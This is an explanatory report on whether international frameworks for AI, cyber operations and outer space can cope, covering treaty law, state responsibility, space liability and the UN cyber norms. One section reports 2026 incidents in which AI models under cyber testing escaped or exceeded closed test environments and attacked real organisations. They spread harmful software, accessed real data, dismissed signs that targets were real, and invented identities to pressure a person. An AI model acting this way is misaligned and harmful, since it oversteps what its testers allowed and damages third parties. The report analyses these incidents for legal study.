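# Are existing international governance frameworks ready for transformative AI, cyber and space technologies?

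## What are the existing frameworks, and what would it mean for them to be ready?

An international governance framework is the body of treaties, voluntary norms, institutions and general law through which states jointly govern a subject. Artificial intelligence (AI), cyber operations (the use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's systems) and activity in outer space each have one. The three frameworks developed in different decades and different UN committees. The main space treaty dates from 1967, when two governments carried out nearly all launches. Most of the UN's norms for state behaviour in cyberspace date from 2015, and AI has no worldwide treaty.

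Observers disagree about whether these arrangements can cope. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, grants that AI exposes gaps in the law but considers it an overstatement to say that governance needs a complete overhaul, since AI mostly speeds up and alters activities that already fall under some state's jurisdiction. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, a short summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that governments have regulated dangerous new technologies badly for decades and that the world needs new standing frameworks so that governments can act before harm occurs. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "coping" would mean, which requires some background on how states make rules.

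### Kinds of international rule

There is no world legislature. States make the law that binds them, mainly through treaties and custom. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) ranks these as the two primary sources.

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that have joined it, whatever it is called. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists the stages of making one. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at a special conference requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose a different rule. Adoption does not bind any state, and if ratification is still required, signing commits a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament has had a say. The treaty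 enters into force when enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those states. Some treaties also require ratification by particular states, which is why the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force.

Changing a treaty is harder still, because an amendment needs the consent of every party unless the treaty provides otherwise. Environmental negotiators worked around this by first agreeing on a framework convention with general aims, then adding protocols with specific duties. For example, states agreed on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which contained the controls, two years later.

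Customary international law is unwritten. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule exists only if there is a general practice among states and they accept it as law. Governments habitually congratulate one another on national days, for example, but this isn't customary law because nobody thinks the law requires it. Custom can bind states that never signed a treaty, which makes it attractive for new technologies. But it needs visible practice to form, and states hide much of what they do in one another's networks.

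Voluntary norms are agreed expectations that create no legal duty. In 2015 a UN expert group recommended a set of them for cyberspace, and the General Assembly then asked states to be guided by the group's report (Kavanagh, 2019, *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*). Such norms can become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when it was adopted in 1948, but some of its provisions later became customary international law.

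Technical standards specify how equipment must work, for example how two computers exchange data. Engineers and companies write most of them. Nobody has to sign these standards, but manufacturers follow them because a device that doesn't comply will not connect to others.

### The consensus rule and the veto

Much of the UN's work on these subjects happens in bodies that decide by consensus. Consensus means that no state formally objects, which is less than unanimity because a government can record its reservations about a text and still let it pass. According to UN legal opinions collected by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2007), most bodies only prefer consensus, and any member can still insist on a vote. A few bodies' rules require consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) identifies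 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as one of these. The General Assembly also told its 2021–2025 working group on cyber security to act by consensus.

The Arms Trade Treaty shows how much the procedure matters. In March 2013 the final negotiating conference had to adopt the text by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. Mexico, supported by Japan, Nigeria and others, proposed going ahead anyway, arguing that the UN has no settled definition of "consensus". Russia called this a manipulation, and the conference president ruled that there was no consensus. Days later the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and it passed by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions. The legal blog post *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* describes this case and a counterexample from the 2010 Cancún climate conference, where the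 president declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection.

Critics say the consensus rule gives every participant a veto. Mexico told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2024 that the veto power in the Conference on Disarmament "directly contributes to the paralysis of this forum". Defenders answer that consensus forces negotiators to take unpopular minorities seriously, and that in security matters the minority may be the states that own the weapons. Defenders have a point, because states that lose a vote on a treaty can still refuse to ratify it. Voting is also common in the disarmament committee. In its eightieth session, by Ebo and Prizeman's count, 49 of the 63 proposals that passed went to a vote, but these votes lead to General Assembly resolutions, which are generally recommendations.

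States can adopt a text by consensus without agreeing to all of it. When the cyber working group adopted its final report in July 2025, the United States did not block it, but then dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and the UN's development goals.

The UN Security Council has fifteen members and, unlike the General Assembly, can impose sanctions that every UN member must carry out. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and only the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention by one of them does not block it. The Charter article reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement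 measures against itself. Two of the five, the United States and China, are home to the leading AI developers.

### The three frameworks in outline

| Subject | Main instrument | Date | Forum | Binding? | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No worldwide treaty; the nearest thing is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, alongside many voluntary principles | 2024 | Council of Europe; the UN, the OECD and summits for voluntary commitments; a Geneva weapons treaty, the CCW, for talks on autonomous weapons | The convention binds states that ratify it; the principles bind nobody | Reports by the parties to one another |
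| Cyber | Eleven voluntary norms, on top of general international law; separate treaties deal with cybercrime | 2015 | The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum that began work in 2026 | Norms no, general law yes | States' own reactions, such as public accusation and sanctions |
| Space | Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | COPUOS, the UN committee on peaceful uses of space; other UN bodies for weapons | Yes, for its parties | Consultations and damage claims between states; no inspectorate in orbit |

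Governance in these fields is less orderly than the table's rows suggest. Kavanagh describes cyber governance as a "regime complex", meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *International governance of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space* (2024) found the same problem in space, and warned that parallel UN processes risked polarising and duplicating the talks. AI governance has large gaps in membership. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that the seven members of the G7 group of rich democracies belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states belonged to none.

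### Transformative AI, and why all three technologies strain the rules

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies, science and security on the scale of the industrial revolution. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a definition like this in 2016 and later complained that readers kept imagining something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions, found them all somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels of change instead of one. The lowest level is narrow but practically irreversible change, such as the effect of nuclear weapons on war, which did not spread through the economy. The next is change to most of daily life, as with electricity, and the highest is change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Even the lowest level is enough to cause trouble for international security,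 so a framework could fail long before AI changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal define transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical rate (reported in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

All these definitions are based on effects. Nobody can certify that a model is transformative by examining it, and by the time statistics show that it is, the course may be fixed. Open Philanthropy makes this point about the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened. However, the economist Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back even unlimited machine intelligence,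 according to a summary of his work in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to a 2025 conference volume. If Jones is right, institutions have more time than the pace of AI research suggests.

AI, cyber tools and satellites differ in most respects, but they share four features that Kavanagh finds across new technologies. Each feature makes them awkward to govern under rules that states wrote for themselves.

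AI, cyber and space technologies have both civil and military uses. A program that finds flaws in a power station's software helps both attackers and the engineers who repair it, and a spacecraft that can tow away a dead satellite can also tow away a working one. States could agree to ban chemical weapons because hardly anyone needs them, but rules for these technologies have to govern uses, which are harder to observe than objects.

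Private firms build and run much of the technology, but a treaty binds a company only through the national law of a state that has joined it. Chesterman notes that a small number of companies decide which frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to build, how quickly to build them, what safeguards to include and when to release them. States also have power because they control markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, but in Chesterman's account these companies and states have no common set of plans.

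The effects also cross borders, so strict rules in one country may only lead a firm to move to a country with laxer ones. The technology changes faster than a treaty that dozens of parliaments must approve.

### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, when control would be easy, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, companies have invested and people have arranged their lives around the product, so "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

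Collingridge's 1980 book proposes remedies, including keeping several technical options open, so that society never depends on one, and preferring systems of many small units to systems of a few huge ones, because small units make it easier to change course.

Later experience supports a milder version of the dilemma. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm by a familiar route, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation. The risks in these fields are hard to calculate, but engineers can build in layers of protection, and technically competent organisations run a limited number of facilities or highly standardised equipment. Regulators struggled when the route to harm was new, when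 the danger depended on how people and governments would react, or when the capability was diffuse and hard to define.

The three technologies differ in how hard they are to govern by these criteria. Orbital debris follows well-known mechanics, so ignorance is a poor excuse for inaction. AI has nearly every feature that makes a technology hard to govern, although the most advanced models, like nuclear power, have the advantage that few organisations can produce them. Parson also warns that even in the successful cases, regulation usually lagged before catching up, which works only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

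### Six tests of readiness

The six tests of readiness below are this report's own. No treaty or UN body has adopted them, and another author might define readiness differently.

- Coverage: does a rule address the harm? Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which left ships without crews in doubt.
- Participation: are the states and firms that matter inside? A ban on anti-satellite weapons would do little if the states that have them stayed out.
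- Obligation: is the rule binding? The Montreal Protocol binds its parties; the Rio Declaration of 1992 on environment and development only states aspirations.
- Verification: can a breach be seen? Seismometers can pick up an underground nuclear test from another continent, but no instrument registers the copying of an AI model.
- Response: does anything follow a breach? The Security Council can order sanctions, unless a permanent member votes no.
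- Adaptation: can the rule change in time? A treaty without an amendment clause changes only when every party agrees.

A framework can pass some of these tests and fail others, and it does not have to be perfect to pass. It has to make the harm less likely or give victims some recourse, as laws against theft do even though thefts still happen. Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Negotiators often win wider membership by softening the duties, and a demand for inspections can drive away the states whose facilities most need inspecting. A long list of members may therefore be a sign of strength, or it may mean that the framework requires little of them.

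## Who answers in law when a company or an AI agent causes harm abroad?

A company that harms someone abroad normally answers in a national court. Its government answers only if international law treats the company's conduct as the government's own, or if the government failed in a separate duty to prevent the harm. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, is not a legal person with obligations, so someone else must answer for the harm it causes. The space treaties specify in advance which state must answer, but for AI and cyber operations states have only general international law.

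### How the general rules work

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, worked for more than four decades on the rules for when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Its final text is available in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Courts and governments treat much of it as customary law, although it is not a treaty.

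Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct, including a failure to act, is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. If either element is missing, there is no wrongful act, however bad the harm.

Attribution is simplest for state organs, such as ministries, courts, armies and town councils. Whatever an organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's act, even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions (Article 7). So a government can't disown a police officer's official acts by saying that the officer broke the rules. The same applies to private bodies that exercise governmental powers under national law, such as a company that runs a prison, but only while they are using those powers.

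Other private conduct is attributed to the state only if the people involved acted on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has read "control" narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. By that standard, licensing an AI company or buying its products is clearly not enough to make a state responsible for what the company does.

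A state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it as its own (Article 11). After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going. The ICJ treated the occupation as an act of Iran from the time of that endorsement.

The next step is to establish that the state breached an international obligation. The obligation must have bound the state when it acted, so ignoring a voluntary norm is not a breach. Conduct can be a breach even if it was legal under the state's own law. A breach is particularly hard to establish for cyber operations, because governments dispute whether an intrusion into a foreign network violates sovereignty.

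A state responsible for a breach must end it and repair the injury. Repair can mean restoring what was there before, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", which is usually an acknowledgement or an apology. No court can order any of this unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The injured state may instead take countermeasures to push the other state into complying. These are steps that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation towards that state.

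### Due diligence

A state may be legally responsible for failing to prevent harm that others cause. Its duty of due diligence requires it to take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. The classic case concerns mines that damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, in 1946. The ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, although the court did not find that Albania had laid them.

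This duty requires only reasonable steps, so a state that took them is not in breach merely because harm happened anyway. Under Article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government that supervises its companies badly may therefore owe other states nothing until those companies cause harm.

Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat it as law. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have said there is too little state practice to make it binding. The UN's 2015 norms say only that states "should not" knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts.

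They also disagree about what the duty would require. On the narrow view, a state has to act once it knows that an attack is coming from its territory. On the broader view, a state also has to act if it should have known about the attack, and it may need to have cybercrime laws and an agency able to respond. Critics of the broader view worry that it would push governments into monitoring all traffic, and that many poorer states couldn't comply.

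Environmental law is more developed. In July 2025 the ICJ advised that customary law obliges every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues from human rights law that states already have to address dangers from AI development within their borders. Courts have held that the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats that no state created, such as natural disasters, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has extended states' responsibility to serious damage that activities on their territory cause to people abroad.

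The argument is strongest for AI that could kill people and much weaker for a stolen database, which threatens nobody's life. Also, the United States, where most of the leading developers are, has never ratified the convention that the Inter-American Court interprets.

### Why space is different

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out (United Nations, 2002). Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Unlike the general rules, Article VI is usually read as not requiring proof that the state instructed or controlled the private body. On that reading, the United States would itself be in breach if an American company broke the treaty in orbit.

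The rule came from the Soviet Union, which had wanted to ban private spaceflight but settled for making governments answer for it. The American delegate readily accepted the Soviet draft and changed only the term for private bodies, according to law professor Jack Wright Nelson's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025).

Some lawyers now argue that "national activities" means only activities already attributable to the state under the general rules. On that reading, a state must still authorise and supervise its companies, but it does not automatically answer for everything they do. This would leave a large gap in state responsibility, since commercial providers carry out about 70 per cent of launches. Nelson thinks the two readings have similar results in practice, because a state cannot lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids, and if it fails to notice a violation,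 other states can accuse it of failing to supervise. Márquez Carrasco, a professor who replied to the post, sees Article VI as a form of due diligence. That seems right, though here the steps a state must take are partly written down.

Article VII makes the launching state liable, which means it must pay for damage even where nobody broke a rule. The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), usually called the Liability Convention, defines a launching state as any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can therefore have several launching states, and if they launched it jointly, a victim's state may claim the full amount from any of them.

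The standard of liability depends on where the damage happens. If a space object hurts people or damages property on the ground, or hits an aircraft in flight, its launching state is absolutely liable, so the claimant does not have to prove fault. People on the ground did not choose the risk and cannot avoid a falling satellite. When the object damages another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault, a term the convention does not define.

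The victim's government brings the claim through diplomatic channels, and the victim does not have to sue in the launching state's courts first. If negotiations have not settled the claim within a year, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. But the commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must "consider in good faith".

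### Cosmos 954 and Iridium–Cosmos

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over north-western Canada on 24 January 1978. According to the claim in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost almost C$14 million.

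Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, explains that Canada left out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in April 1981, more than three years after the crash, which was just under half of the claim and a little over a fifth of the total cost.

Canada had strong evidence that the debris was Soviet. The Soviet Union had registered the launch, one fragment had Cyrillic writing on it, and a Soviet representative admitted the debris's origin at a UN meeting within weeks. But Canada still had to argue that compensation for damage includes clean-up costs. The Liability Convention covers death, injury and "loss of or damage to property", and Canada claimed that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use. The settlement did not resolve the question.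 Its text, available on UNOOSA's page *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, does not mention the convention, and the Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability.

Canada got some money because liability was absolute, and probably got it faster than if it had needed to show that the Soviet Union was careless. The case is weaker evidence that the rules can make an unwilling state pay in full.

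Fault-based liability has worked less well. On 10 February 2009, a working communications satellite owned by the American company Iridium collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, nearly 800 kilometres above Siberia. Both broke up, leaving some 2,000 fragments large enough to track. To claim under the convention, the United States would have had to show that Russia was at fault, but Cosmos 2251 could no longer manoeuvre and no binding rule had required Russia to remove it. Russia could also have replied that only Iridium's satellite was able to move. Iridium's satellite had gone up on a Russian rocket from Kazakhstan, which arguably made Russia a launching state of both satellites and complicated any claim further.

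Neither government made a claim. According to Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention (1972)*, Cosmos 954 is still the only case in which a state has formally invoked the convention. That may partly be because satellites rarely hurt anyone. But in orbit, where collisions are most likely, "fault" means little until states agree on what a careful operator does.

### The AI testing incidents of 2026

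Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can break into computers to learn which safeguards it needs. The model is supposed to attack invented targets on a closed network. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during these tests.

Anthropic (2026) published the fullest account in September, in an alignment assessment (a study of whether a model behaves as it should). It covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 outside systems. In another, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. When Anthropic first reported the incidents in July, it considered this the most serious impact.

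Google and Meta described similar events involving the same evaluation company, Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May and, by Google's account, stopped each time it identified the systems as real. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration during Irregular's testing for one model's intrusion into a third party's service. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke out of a closed test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

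The victims mostly could not tell who had attacked them. Finding this out is also called "attribution" in cyber security, and a legal claim can't begin without it. Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that the model was its own, according to Reuters reporting cited in Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two victims the company had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic found the oldest incident, from January, more than six months later. These victims know what happened because the developers looked through their own records and told them.

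### The incidents under the general law

Anthropic did not name the victims or say where they are. Suppose one was a Canadian company and Canada wanted to bring a claim against the United States.

The claim would probably fail at attribution. The developer and the evaluator are private companies that were testing a commercial product. Nothing in their disclosures suggests that the US government instructed them, controlled the tests or adopted the results. The model's independence doesn't help Canada either, because if a company's conduct isn't attributable to the state, its software's conduct isn't either.

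Canada's remaining argument is due diligence. It would first have to persuade the United States that the duty exists in cyberspace, then show that US officials knew, or should have known, of the danger. That is difficult for any incident before July, because the companies themselves did not know. Canada might also have to show serious harm, and a few hundred rows of data may not qualify.

A similar claim about a test in 2027 would be stronger. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that its models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulation of such a situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic cautions that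 simulated results may not carry over to real conditions. Still, a government that has read these findings and does not require companies to isolate such tests can't easily claim ignorance of the risk after another incident.

If Canada did prove a breach, it could seek compensation for the cost of investigating and repairing the victim's systems, and assurances that the failure would not recur. The victim could more realistically sue in the United States. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence under US law, and an employer can be liable when an employee breaks in. But a model is not an employee, so a claimant would more likely have to prove negligence, perhaps against a developer and an evaluator who each blame the other. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not sue for the time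 being and that US law needed amending.

One incident from the same summer involved a state directly. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents in its own cyber tests had carried out "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations", which included inventing online identities to pressure someone into approving harmful code. The institute is part of the British government, so its conduct is legally attributable to the United Kingdom. This holds even if the agents went beyond what the testers wanted, because the testers' own decisions are attributable as well. Britain could not easily plead force majeure, the excuse for unforeseen events beyond a state's control, because the excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation, and the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards.

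A government agency's test would be fairly easy to attribute to its state, but a claimant would still have to show that the state breached international law. The United Kingdom is among the states that doubt whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, so a claimant may not be able to rely on a violation of sovereignty. A company could cause much the same harm in the same kind of test, but the law connects only the agency's test to a state, and even then does not clearly require that state to pay.

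### The incidents under space-style rules

If the Outer Space Treaty's two articles applied to frontier AI as they do to spacecraft, the United States would be responsible for the developer's tests, and no one would need to establish who controlled them. It would have had to authorise the tests and keep supervising them, which would probably have meant checking that the test network was closed. In fact, Anthropic chose its own outside investigator, the nonprofit evaluator METR, and set the terms by contract.

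Canada would not have to prove carelessness, because the damage happened on Earth. It would have a year after learning about the incident to make a claim, so the long delay before discovery would not bar the claim.

The definition of damage would be a problem, however, because the drafters had falling debris in mind. It is doubtful whether copied data or a stolen password counts as damage to property. Canada could argue, as it did in 1979, that cleanup costs are recoverable. A victim in the developer's own country would gain nothing, because the Liability Convention excludes damage to the launching state's nationals. Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York, would therefore have to rely on the US courts.

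### Should there be an Article VI for AI?

The main argument for making governments answer for harm their companies cause abroad is that it would give them a reason to supervise those companies. At present, a government can usually say the matter is private. If it were responsible, it would want to know what its companies were testing and how. Victims would also have a defendant that can pay, and their own government could approach it directly.

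Legal systems already hold whoever carries out certain dangerous activities liable for the harm, regardless of care. The Tech Policy Press article calls for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, a label American courts apply to activities such as blasting. In its Cosmos 954 claim, Canada went further and argued that absolute liability was already a general principle of law for fields with a high degree of risk. If Canada was right, that principle might cover some AI without a new treaty. But the Soviet Union settled without conceding the point, and few governments would accept such a principle for AI now.

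*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks at how nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and financial crises are handled to find ways to compensate foreign victims of AI. These include strict liability, "channelling" (making one party in a supply chain pay, whoever was to blame) and pooled funds with many contributors. A pooled fund has an advantage over Article VI when no one can identify the AI model that caused the damage.

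The most practical objection is scale. By Nelson's figures, a rocket lifted off about every 28 hours in 2025, and a government can license each launch. Anthropic's first review alone covered 141,006 test runs. A regulator could not authorise each of them, so it would have to license developers or types of test instead. Such licensing is feasible for the few companies that build frontier models, but much less so for everyone who uses one.

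It is also unclear which state would answer. A launch happens at a known place and time, yet the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that a broad reading of Article VI can make more than one state responsible for a single private activity. An AI agent might be developed in one country and run in a second on the instructions of a user in a third. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. Any liability rule would first need a way to trace what an AI system does back to a human, a company or a state, and Chesterman's more modest suggestion is a minimum of transparency to make that possible.

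Others object that taxpayers should not cover private risks. Robison, in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment*, argues that blanket state responsibility may be unworkable or inequitable even in space, now that companies operate there without government help. Tran raises the same worry about public money for AI. A state can partly meet this objection by making companies carry insurance or repay what it has paid out, as some national space laws do. State responsibility could also give companies influence over international law. Some scholars argue that if a company's acts are legally the state's, they also count as state practice, from which customary law forms. A government that stayed silent while its AI companies acted on their own view of the law might then help turn that view into law.

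The politics have also changed since 1967. The United States accepted Article VI when private spaceflight had barely begun and the rule placed little burden on it. Tran doubts that states in an AI arms race would agree to binding liability, and any agreement would have to include the United States and China, the two countries with the most to pay.

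## Do the UN's cyber norms and the cybercrime treaties restrain attacks?

Eleven voluntary norms, agreed at the UN in 2015, describe how governments should behave in cyberspace. Two cybercrime treaties require governments that join them to outlaw hacking and help one another's police. The norms have so far done little to restrain governments determined to attack. The treaties are more useful, but mostly when the government where the hackers live wants to catch them.

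### How states wrote the norms

Russia brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998, and from 2004 the Assembly assigned it to small groups of government experts. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six of these groups. They worked by consensus, and two ended without a report.

The 2013 group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. The 2015 group, with experts from twenty states including the United States, China and Russia, wrote the eleven norms. The next group failed in 2017 because its members could not agree how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and war applies to cyber operations.

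In 2018 the Assembly adopted rival resolutions that set up an expert group, which the United States wanted, and a working group open to all UN members, which Russia wanted. Both groups endorsed the norms in 2021. A second working group met from 2021 to 2025. Its most practical product was a directory of officials whom other governments can contact in a crisis, but it achieved less on international law. Digital Watch, a news service on digital diplomacy, reported that many delegations complained in the closing talks that the draft report had dropped its references to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, but kept minority proposals for new treaties.

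### What the norms ask of states

Three of the eleven norms concern critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and water supplies:

- A state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public.
- A state should protect its own critical infrastructure.
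- A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb an attack coming from its own territory.

The reference to international law in the first of these narrows the norm a great deal, because a government that considers its operation lawful can say that the norm doesn't cover it. Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical.

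Under the norm on misuse of territory, the voluntary counterpart of due diligence, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. At the UN in July 2026, South Africa interpreted this to mean that a state must take reasonable steps against harmful activity coming from its territory once it has been told about it.

Another norm encourages states to report vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit, responsibly and to share information about remedies. A manufacturer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. But intelligence agencies have a reason to keep flaws secret, because they can use them to break into foreign networks, and the norm does not forbid this secrecy. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly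 used for years before Microsoft learned of it.

Under the other six norms, states should cooperate on security in general, weigh all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident, help one another against crime and terrorism, respect human rights online, keep supply chains free of hidden malicious functions, and not interfere with one another's computer emergency teams.

### The Global Mechanism

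The Global Mechanism, the permanent successor to the working groups, held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July. It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with few experts. It runs in five-year cycles, with a plenary and thematic group meetings in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. The chair changes every two years, and the first is Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN.

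All decisions in the UN's Global Mechanism require consensus, as López reminded delegates on the opening morning of the July meetings, according to the UN's machine-made transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). In March, this rule had kept states from adopting an agenda. Iran and Russia wanted one item to follow a particular paragraph of the working group's report more closely, and the EU and Canada replied that singling out one paragraph would reopen the deal, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. López consulted over the following months, and in July the plenary adopted an agenda for both 2026 and 2027.

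That agenda was the plenary's main formal decision, and the plenary added no norms to the existing eleven. López confirmed Australia and Egypt to lead a thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead one on building states' capacities. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a meeting summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who objected to the chair choosing the groups' leaders. They wanted an election or the explicit consent of all members. Delegations gave national statements on each of the Mechanism's five subjects, starting with threats such as ransomware, spyware and disruption to undersea cables.

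The thematic groups' first meetings, in New York from 7 to 11 December 2026, focus on protecting critical infrastructure, according to APC's *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*. The groups are informal and can only make recommendations. These must go back to the plenary, where one state can block them.

A permanent forum saves diplomats from arguing every few years about what should replace the current one. But EU Cyber Direct notes that the earlier working groups reached agreement partly because their time was running out, and the Mechanism has no such deadline. EU Cyber Direct expects the first cycle to produce unglamorous but important results, such as turning the contact directory into a working crisis line. That seems a fair standard, since few of the states present in July appeared ready to act on anything larger.

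### Keeping experts out

Companies own and run most of the internet, and private researchers often discover attacks before governments do. States therefore agreed to admit outside organisations to the Mechanism's plenaries, where they can speak but not negotiate. Under the rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, an organisation is admitted only if no state objects. An objecting state doesn't have to give a reason. The chair can consult it for up to three months but cannot overrule it.

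In the first round, 92 organisations applied and states blocked 50 of them. Russia alone objected to 43, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations on the blocked list, so they have an interest in the matter, but EU Cyber Direct gives the same totals. López approached all eight objecting states, and none withdrew its objections. Britain complained that the states had excluded experts from the University of Exeter who had helped write a handbook for governments preparing a legal position on cyber operations.

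Supporters of the objections reply that every state accepted this procedure by consensus and it keeps the talks from becoming political. Some also think that governments should do this work alone. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) describes López's plan to bring non-governmental organisations into the thematic groups as "debatable". NAIIS, a Russian association, is itself a non-governmental organisation and took part in her online meeting before the plenary.

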